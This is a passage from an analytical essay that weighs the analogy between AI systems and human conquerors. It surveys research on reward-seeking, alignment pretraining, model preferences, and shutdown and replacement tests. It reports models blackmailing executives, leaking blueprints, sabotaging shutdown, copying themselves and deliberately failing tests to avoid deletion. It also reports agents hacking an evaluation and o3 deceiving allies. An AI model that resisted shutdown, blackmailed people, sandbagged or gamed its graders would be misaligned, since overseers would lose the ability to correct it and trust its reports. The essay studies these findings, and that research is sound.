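A male chimpanzee can gain by killing a neighbour, but when training compares a model's answers with one another, no answer can score higher by harming the rest. This kind of training therefore gives a model no direct reason to want to defeat anyone, unless the task itself is a contest, as in OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. While a grader is watching, a model that seeks reward is more like a dog working for treats than a conquistador, because it defers to what it thinks the grader wants.

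But the late version of o3 deferred to its grader at the expense of the supervisor it had made a promise to. A model that valued reward for its own sake would get even more of it by taking control of the grader, if it could, a possibility Højmark and colleagues also raise. It would then be seeking power as a means to reward, as Bostrom and Omohundro predict, with no interest in rank.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish this model from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The second model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect it. Their results show that reward-seeking grew during o3's training, but because their method can't tell the two kinds of model apart, the results don't show what o3 would do if nobody could grade it.

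### Breeders, stopwatches and strays

Most AI development still looks like breeding, because people decide which models to train further, release or withdraw. The closest parallel to Belyaev's foxes is training in which people judge a model's answers directly and reward good conduct.

Automated grading is more like breeding greyhounds by the stopwatch, where people choose the test but don't look at each dog's temperament. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which a program checks only whether an agent completed its task, so the agent is rewarded for finishing even when a person would have wanted it to stop. This still counts as domestication by Boudry and Friederich's definition, since humans control what gets copied. But it selects for finishing the task, and any habit that helps an agent finish can spread too. One might expect such a process to produce the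 promise-breaking seen in o3.

Sales to companies and armies more closely resemble the competition Hendrycks describes, although people still make the choices. Selfish traits could spread in these markets if they benefited the buyer and the law did not make the buyer pay for the harm they caused.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion in full for one case, AI that has "gone feral". If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied from copy to copy, and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour those best at surviving. After many generations, such systems might strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich think AI could go feral if a rogue actor arranged it or people released an AI by mistake.

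They add that a superintelligent AI would probably plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make AI less like a wild animal, but humans still would not be choosing its traits. An AI that designed its successors would have reason to give them its own goals. If training had left it with a goal that people would want to correct, it could be dangerous even before it designed any successors.

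## Language models trained on human writing: what they inherit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in none of the answers never spread. A language model gets most of its initial behavior from pretraining. By the time developers begin to reward its answers, the model can already continue a contract, a love letter or a confession much as a person would.

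In pretraining, a network takes a fragment of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts all the numbers in the network to reduce that error. A network will better predict the letter in which Melchor Verdugo told his mother about his encomienda in Peru, for example, if it captures what a settler wanted and what he thought would impress his family. It has to be able to write like someone who wanted vassals, though it doesn't have to want them itself.

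Later training narrows this range. Developers typically train the model on example conversations with a helpful assistant, train it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, and then use reinforcement learning. Afterward, the model usually writes as one character, though it can still write as many others.

### Raised among the people it might conquer

Matthew Barnett, who objects to most analogies for AI, expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and to fill "largely human-shaped holes in our world". He thinks they will share people's concepts because they learned from people's data. He also expects that customers will want systems they can trust, that people will inspect and select them, and that oversight will increase as their effects grow. Barnett offers this as a picture rather than an argument, and accepts that plenty could still go wrong.

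In Barnett's view, an AI would learn how to behave from the same people it might one day be able to overpower. Most conquerors learned this elsewhere, as Cortés did in Spain before he went to Mexico.

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training a friendly AI should be easier than raising a child, which people manage routinely. Parents cannot choose everything a child sees or look inside the child's head, whereas developers choose all of a model's training data, decide exactly what to reward, and can change its network directly. Developers can also test the same model in a huge number of situations, restoring it to its original state each time.

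They add that human values must be fairly simple, because nearly everyone shares them and children learn them within a few years. An AI that learned morality early would want to help people keep it moral as it became more capable. Each generation of controllable AI could also help control the next.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, apply similar reasoning to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape human behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network that produces the behaviour, so they think it is more like learning in a brain. They write that you can predict that someone raised in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

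This is a good reply to anyone who infers from human evolution that training must produce unpredictable goals, but the example supports it less than it seems to. Medieval Christians learned that usury was a sin, and many lent at interest anyway. Their upbringing predicted what they would say about usury better than what they would do when they could profit from it.

### Knowing what people value

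The gap between holding a view and acting on it is also the main subject of *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to Belrose and Pope. It accepts that a clever AI will easily learn what humans value, but argues, "Knowing what humans want doesn't make AI care." Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer likewise didn't establish whether the model would act on the views it expressed.

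Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would make hidden treachery hard to maintain. Suppose two networks give identical answers to every training question, but one would betray its developers if it ever had a safe opportunity. Their errors are the same, so the error alone gives gradient descent nothing to correct. But Belrose and Pope argue that the parts of the treacherous network that sustain its plan don't help it answer the questions, and gradient descent could improve the answers by repurposing those parts.

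The reply is that a hidden motive may not need many parts of its own. An AI with almost any goal could work out that it should score well for now, and the planning ability it used to work this out would be useful on every training question. If so, gradient descent would improve the planning and leave the goal unchanged. Nobody has settled which account is correct for large models.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, from their AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope also reject the claim that schemers are likely merely because a schemer could have so many goals. Their objection here is stronger because, as with Turner's theorems, the number of possible goals is little evidence of which ones training will produce.

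Access to a network's numbers is also less useful than it sounds if nobody can interpret them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls the gap between having access to the numbers and understanding them huge, and points to the slow pace of research on what goes on inside models.

Belrose and Pope put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that competition and coordination problems would make him pessimistic even if an easy technical solution existed. He also observed that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Belrose answered that nobody should expect the brain's reward system to remove every secret desire, and that developers can interrupt an AI's reasoning or return it to an earlier state.

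Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's essay, agreed with much of the optimists' case, including that AI should be able to imitate human value judgements faithfully. One of his doubts concerns how people learn to value cooperation. He suspects they do so partly because they live among many others who are about as capable as they are. By the same process, an AI that spent its time with other AI systems might come to care about those systems instead of humans. The conquistadors had a similar arrangement, in which partners owed each other a share of the proceeds but had no obligations to the Incas.

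Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a chatbot's friendly character to a role and the AI itself to "an unseen actress who, for now, is playing this character". He and Nate Soares argue that many different goals could lead an AI to play at being nice, and that its assurances are weak evidence because developers trained it until it gave such assurances.

Barnett and colleagues object that anyone's good behaviour could hide bad motives. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd. They are right that a mere possibility shouldn't alarm anyone. But people trust the coworker partly because they know what other humans are like, and because nobody has spent months adjusting the coworker's brain to make such gestures more likely. There is also now some specific evidence about AI. The late version of o3 that Højmark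 and colleagues studied tended to keep or break its promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted, so its good behaviour was much closer to acting than to kindness. This result doesn't automatically apply to the chatbots people use, which have had safety training.

### Amodei's doubts about both sides

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, is an essay on the dangers of AI by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He then asks how likely it is to choose to.

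Amodei rejects the view, which he attributes to LeCun, that AI models couldn't come to seek power because developers train them to do what people ask. Models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated without anyone intending it. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce a drive for power because a model practises many different tasks, learns that power helps with all of them, and applies that lesson in the real world. Amodei says people who make this argument mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof.

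His main objection is to the hidden assumption that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining. Later training is believed to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

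Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though a participant in the discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* defended him. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a single goal, since one insatiable goal among many would be enough. But Amodei's point about means is strong. Unlike the coffee robot, a model that had learned to do errands the way a decent person does them would take more into account than getting the coffee.

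Amodei thinks models will develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebelling might come to expect itself to rebel. A model might also decide that humans deserve extermination for what they do to animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat all the other players. Amodei doesn't count these as power-seeking exactly. He adds that a model could get a power-loving personality from fiction or pretraining, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an "evil mastermind" more than anything a mastermind might achieve.

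One of Anthropic's experiments illustrates how such a thing could start. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in production environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei believes Claude had decided it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments, so cheating no longer implied anything about its character.

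Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk that will not be trivial to address. He thinks that because the simple story about power fails, people should worry less about it and more about behaviour nobody has anticipated. He runs an AI company, so he has an interest in concluding that careful companies can manage the danger, although most of his examples are unlikely to help sell AI.

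### Changing what a model reads about AI

The suggestion that stories of rebellion could make AI rebellious can be tested. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion fragments of text, varying only the material about AI. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed about 9 per cent of the main training data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and considering but rejecting the tempting option in the other's.

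Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The bad option, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, was always useful for a wide range of goals, so the scenarios come close to testing instrumental convergence. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

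| What the model read | Chose the bad action, article questions | Chose the bad action, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the first model's 45 per cent is not evidence that ordinary text had made it inclined to seek power. The extra stories of bad behaviour raised that rate only to chance level and had no effect on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to those questions.

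The effect also survived later training. All four models were trained further on the same example conversations and paired answers, including some safety examples. When they were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily target behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

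Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and did not use reinforcement learning, which matters a great deal in current systems. Good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more widely. And the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent cannot be attributed only to the removal of stories about rebellion.

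The experiment is also limited as evidence about conquest. Tice and colleagues varied the training text about how AI behaves but not the text about how people behave, so all four models were trained on the same histories of human empires. The results therefore don't measure how much ambition a model picks up from human conquerors, though they modestly support Amodei's worry about expectations and give rather more support to his hope of teaching a good character.

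### Which outcomes models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for inherited motives more directly. They presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model would prefer. They repeated the questions with the order reversed. Then they fitted a score to each outcome, allowing for inconsistency:

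P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance, or how much the score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have average scores of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better. Circular preferences, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. This consistency emerged without the deliberate self-improvement that Omohundro had in mind. The scores of different models also grew more alike as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in their training data.

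To test for power-seeking, the researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and by whether that power relied on force. Models of all sizes moderately preferred power without force. Larger models tended strongly to reject power that depended on force, though a few capable ones did not. This aversion strengthened with ability, which is some of the best evidence against attributing a conqueror's motives to language models.

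Other results were less reassuring. Many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves multiplied. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to future changes in their values, as Bostrom's list of instrumental goals would predict. However, Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

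Most people would also put their own wellbeing above a stranger's, so GPT-4o's selfishness might be copied from ours. But it is hard to know what a model's choice between A and B means, because the researchers allowed no other answer and the choice had no consequences. When they asked open questions instead, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore have some predictive value beyond the forced choices, but a model that rejects force on a questionnaire might still use it when it has something to gain.

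### Models at war

Strategy games give models something to win. In 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, set language models against one another at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then move their armies at the same time. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely through deception. For example, o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by suggesting a shared draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed it.

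A player can win Diplomacy only by taking territory, so a model's expansion in the game is less informative than the differences between models. The models had all learned from much the same human writing, including a great deal about betrayal, yet some were much more likely than others to betray an ally. Later training seems to have led them to use whatever they inherited from that writing differently.

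Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported in February 2026 on a simulated nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. They could back down, but none ever did, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

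The models' training data certainly included writing about the moral aversion to nuclear weapons that Tannenwald credits with restraining Truman, but that aversion did little to restrain the models. However, they were playing the leaders of hostile states in a crisis, and human players also do things in war games that they would not do in office. Payne's results are better evidence of how models portray leaders under threat than of how models would act on their own behalf. The results matter most for a government considering asking a model for advice.

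### Human motives without human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by language models as evidence of "alien drives". The list includes cheating on coding tasks, flattering users, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues make the stronger argument on this point. They reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people have always cheated and flattered, and Hitler was a real person.

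But the conquerors were human too, so the less alien a model's motives are, the more closely it resembles them. Pretraining also offers an answer to the objection that AI did not evolve. People with evolved drives wrote the training text, so a model could learn from it to act on greed, pride or a wish for revenge. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues made the related point that an ordinary human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons.

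Most writers were not conquerors, and some attacked conquest. Bartolomé de las Casas held an encomienda before he spent decades denouncing what Spaniards did to the people of the Americas. A model can imitate Las Casas as easily as Verdugo, and developers have good reason to prefer Las Casas.

An inherited motive also seems easier to change than an evolved one. Belyaev took decades to breed tame foxes, while Tice and colleagues changed most of their model's bad choices by adding a small amount of text at the end of pretraining. This also makes a good character less secure. Anthropic found that a little cheating made Claude's character worse.

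A decent character may not be enough either. In Carlsmith's account, most people don't seek power partly because they live among equals and under laws, and a model that copied such a person perfectly would have the person's habits but not those circumstances. Byrnes gives a different reason for concern in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He traces much of human restraint to what he calls Approval Reward, a brain mechanism that makes other people's good opinion rewarding. Language models imitate people who have this mechanism, which may be why the models seldom behave ruthlessly, but he expects future AI that learns in other ways to lack it.

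So learning from human writing makes human conquest a weaker guide to how AI will behave, because that writing gives developers a large stock of decent behaviour to build on. The larger models' stated dislike of force suggests that developers have used it. But learning from humans does not support the stronger claim that AI has no source for a conqueror's motives. Human writing also does not account for everything a model does, since the early and late versions of o3 behaved so differently after the same pretraining.

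## Shutdown and replacement tests: whether current models protect themselves

The coffee robot has a task, a warning that someone may switch it off, and a way to prevent that. Companies now connect language models to email, files and other software, so a model can be in a similar position. Since 2024, researchers have put models in invented situations where they could continue only by resisting shutdown or replacement, and have counted how often they resisted.

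### Threatened with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, usually with instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with this prompt wording.

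An agent that protects itself only to achieve its goal should care less about being replaced by a system with the same goal. Anthropic came close to testing this in a version of its experiment where Alex had no assigned goal and the new system, according to the emails, had the same priorities but performed better.

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had opposite goals | Blackmail when the replacement had the same goals |
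|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved roughly as instrumental convergence predicts, but Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which sounds like a final goal. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, or reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

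A different test removed self-preservation as a motive. The model read emails guaranteeing that it would keep its role, but the company's new direction conflicted with its assigned goal, and a supposed rival that shared the goal asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them at least sometimes, from 4 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 per cent for three others. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in turn. Each led to some leaks, but the rate ranged from 84 per cent for a goal of protecting individual autonomy to 2 per cent for one of putting ethical principles first. The same harmful act served many goals, as Bostrom would expect, but how often the model leaked depended heavily on which goal it had.

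Instructions helped only partly. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. A similar ban on disclosing confidential information lowered the leak rate from 96 to 75 per cent.

Without a threat or a conflict of goals, the models did nothing wrong except for one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. But the high rates come from a situation that Anthropic designed to produce them. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more, and they closed off the peaceful alternatives. They also acknowledge that mentioning the affair next to the shutdown may have suggested to the models that they should use it.

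### Shutdown before the work is done

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through a series of maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would shut it down. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. The Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

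Palisade later extended the tests. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with resistance as high as 97 per cent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade also tried a stronger instruction, telling models that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. According to Chin, this reduced but did not end resistance in most models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Models that already resisted did so somewhat more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

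Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suggests that conflicting instructions, rather than self-preservation, may explain the resistance to shutdown. A model told to finish the maths and to accept shutdown can't do both, and it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, while Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

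| What Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Complying takes priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown request came after it had submitted its answers. When it failed to comply, its written reasoning referred to a need to finish the task or save its work. In 89 per cent of the failures that followed an advance warning, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clear instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified instructions were less effective when Google DeepMind tried them, so the exact wording seems to explain much of the disagreement.

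A model with a perfect score in 1,000 runs may still occasionally resist shutdown. If it resisted 0.3 per cent of the time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.997^1000) of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. A 0.3 per cent rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves say that resistance might return in a modified test.

Their results are good evidence against a survival drive. Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to complete the task. But the coffee robot also has no goal beyond its task. One reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that the models had reasoned just as instrumental convergence predicts. The reader argued that clear orders overrode that reasoning in this case, but that nobody can write an order against every harmful act that might help with a task.

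One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because that would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model protect itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary obedience, explained everything they had seen.

The reader seems right that Russell's argument needs only the narrow kind. But unlike Russell's robot, the models gave up the task as soon as their instructions clearly ranked shutdown above it, so finishing it was not their only goal. This gives some support to LeCun's view that safeguards can work, although the 84 per cent in the second version shows that an instruction that sounds clear to its author can still be too unclear to work.

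### Hinton's account of a chatbot that copied itself

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that had learned of its coming replacement and copied itself to another server, adding that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) compares this with transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test. The researchers had told the chatbot that it must advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They gave it a company email explaining that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The materials also said that the chatbot could copy itself.

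Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document Anthropic published about Claude 4. When asked whether Claude had a survival instinct, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals would realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He said "it will derive this goal" even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving.

His answer is more defensible than his lecture. Nobody told the chatbot to survive, so its behaviour fits the claim that survival can follow from another goal. But the transcripts don't support his lecture's claim that such systems "want to survive like we do", and an audience that didn't know about the instructions would have been misled about how readily a chatbot tries to preserve itself. Chin reports that when Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and signs that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself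 in only about 2 per cent of tests. Apollo said its tests showed what a model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that the argument about subgoals misunderstands intelligence. A person fetching someone a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. That is true, but people have many other concerns, and fetching coffee is a short errand. The chatbot had been instructed to ignore every other concern. Mitchell's objection is therefore stronger against the word "any" in Hinton's answer than against his account of what an agent with a single overriding goal would do. She adds that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role.

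Quanta also quotes the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it must constantly maintain. On his view, survival would have to be its core goal, not a subgoal. He may be right about what caring requires, but the coffee robot doesn't need to care about surviving in that sense.

The article suggests that companies spread such stories because they make good advertising. That could explain why a company publicises them, but Apollo and Palisade, which don't sell language models, have found similar behaviour.

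### The same model as incumbent and challenger

It is hard to tell from the shutdown tests whether a model is protecting itself or trying to finish its task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by asking for a recommendation. They describe an AI system that a company already uses and a possible replacement with a higher average score on three to five standard tests. They first tell a model that it is the current system and ask whether the company should switch. Then they ask again with the same scores, but tell the model that it is the replacement.

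A model may reasonably judge that a small improvement is or isn't worth the trouble of switching, but its answer shouldn't depend on whether it is the old system or the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when assigned that role, but installing the new one when assigned the other. Of the 23 models tested, 13 had rates above 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast had the highest, 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, 3.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for the slightly older GPT-5.1.

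A model that answered by tossing a coin would favour itself in both roles a quarter of the time, so some of the lower rates look unremarkable. But it would favour the other system in both roles just as often, and most models almost never did. In a more detailed count for some of the models, the answers fell out as follows:

| Model | Chose the new system in both roles | Chose the old system in both roles | Favoured itself in both roles | Favoured the other system in both roles |
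|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.8% | 0.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% | 2.9% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended reasoning | 63.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also biased, but against itself. In another test, which used real models' names and published scores, it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues think its safety training may have made it too deferential.

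The bias shrinks as the challenger's advantage grows. The average gap between the two systems ranged from zero to five percentage points, and the bias was strongest when the gap was below two. At that range, incumbents tended to bring up integration costs or proven reliability, which nobody had mentioned, and dismissed the same costs when they were challengers. In one case, a model wrote in its private reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to raise stability and integration costs as reasons to keep the old one. When the gap was larger, more models conceded as incumbents that the company should switch.

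It can be sensible not to switch systems for a tiny gain, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. When the gap was small, the models often preferred the old system in that role too. But Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning was inconsistent mostly as the incumbent. Across all the scenarios, it agreed with its outside judgement about 86 per cent of the time as challenger and only 32 per cent as incumbent.

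What the incumbent was protecting is harder to determine. A sentence or two in the prompt decided which system the model was, and it immediately favoured that system. Real names also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. Describing the challenger as a fine-tuned version of the incumbent lowered Qwen's bias by 9 to 17 points. An agent that wanted its goals to survive might well prefer a similar successor, but brand loyalty would produce the same pattern.

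Two models showed less bias when they reasoned more, contrary to the usual expectation that better reasoning leads to more self-protection. The bias of Qwen3-30B fell from 76.6 to 33.2 per cent in the version with extended reasoning, and that of gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high. The researchers found no evidence that the models were hiding the bias because they had realised this was a test. When they suppressed signs of such awareness in two models, the bias did not rise. These results suggest that much of the bias is a hasty habit of speaking for the assigned role, which a model may correct if it thinks for longer.

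### Stories about machines that refuse to die

A model that resists replacement might also be imitating the stories of rebellious AI that worry Amodei, and the scenario in Anthropic's blackmail test resembles a thriller. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models protecting other models from shutdown. The researchers similarly thought the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect others.

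Experiments on training support part of this explanation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models trained on single replies that treated their continued operation as worth preserving then argued against shutdown in new, longer conversations. Training can also make models less likely to protect themselves. Chin reports that Anthropic used examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI to reduce blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a test, and that recent Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in the original scenario. This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found about training text, though it doesn't prove that stories caused the blackmail.

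*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, covers Anthropic's blackmail study and an earlier study of Claude. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak, because the studies cannot show whether the models had an instrumental goal or the scenarios triggered simpler patterns of behavior. A motive imitated from stories would still be a problem if the model could act on it, but it would depend more on whether the situation resembled a story than on whether resistance was useful.

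### Newer models

Good results on the blackmail test don't necessarily carry over to other tests. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 15 models, including several released in the second half of that year. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. The researchers check what the agent does as well as what it says.

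The agents delayed, argued against or blocked the outcome the person needed in 26.4 per cent of nearly 7,000 runs. The rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 61 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, so even models from one company differ greatly. The definition is broad, however, and includes handing the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43 per cent of its cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases were more serious. It acted covertly in 55 per cent of them and blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten.

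Agents showed self-preservation most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 per cent of those runs. Both are resources of the kind on Bostrom's list. Requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

Some results suggest that the agents were protecting themselves. They blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12 per cent when they faced restriction instead. They deliberately failed a knowledge test 24 per cent of the time if a high score would lead to their deletion, but 5 per cent if it had no such consequence.

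Other results suggest that agents also resist for the sake of the task or other people. Agents resisted uninstalling themselves and deleting their memory in 10 per cent of cases, but this rose to 54 per cent when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agent. Across all cases of self-preservation, agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37 per cent, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent.

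Telling these agents that someone would review their decisions had no significant effect on how often they blocked the outcome. A calculating agent like the coffee robot would be less likely to resist if someone were sure to notice and retaliate. Many of these agents seem instead to have been following habits or arguments that appealed to them, without weighing the risk.

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of such behaviour outside tests. The incidents of summer 2026 came closer, although they too began during evaluations. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face hack to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that the agents coordinated to acquire resources and investigated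 "their own mortality". The hack is good evidence that agents will break rules to get something useful to them, but they were seeking a better score, which doesn't require a wish to survive.

### An agent that expects to win

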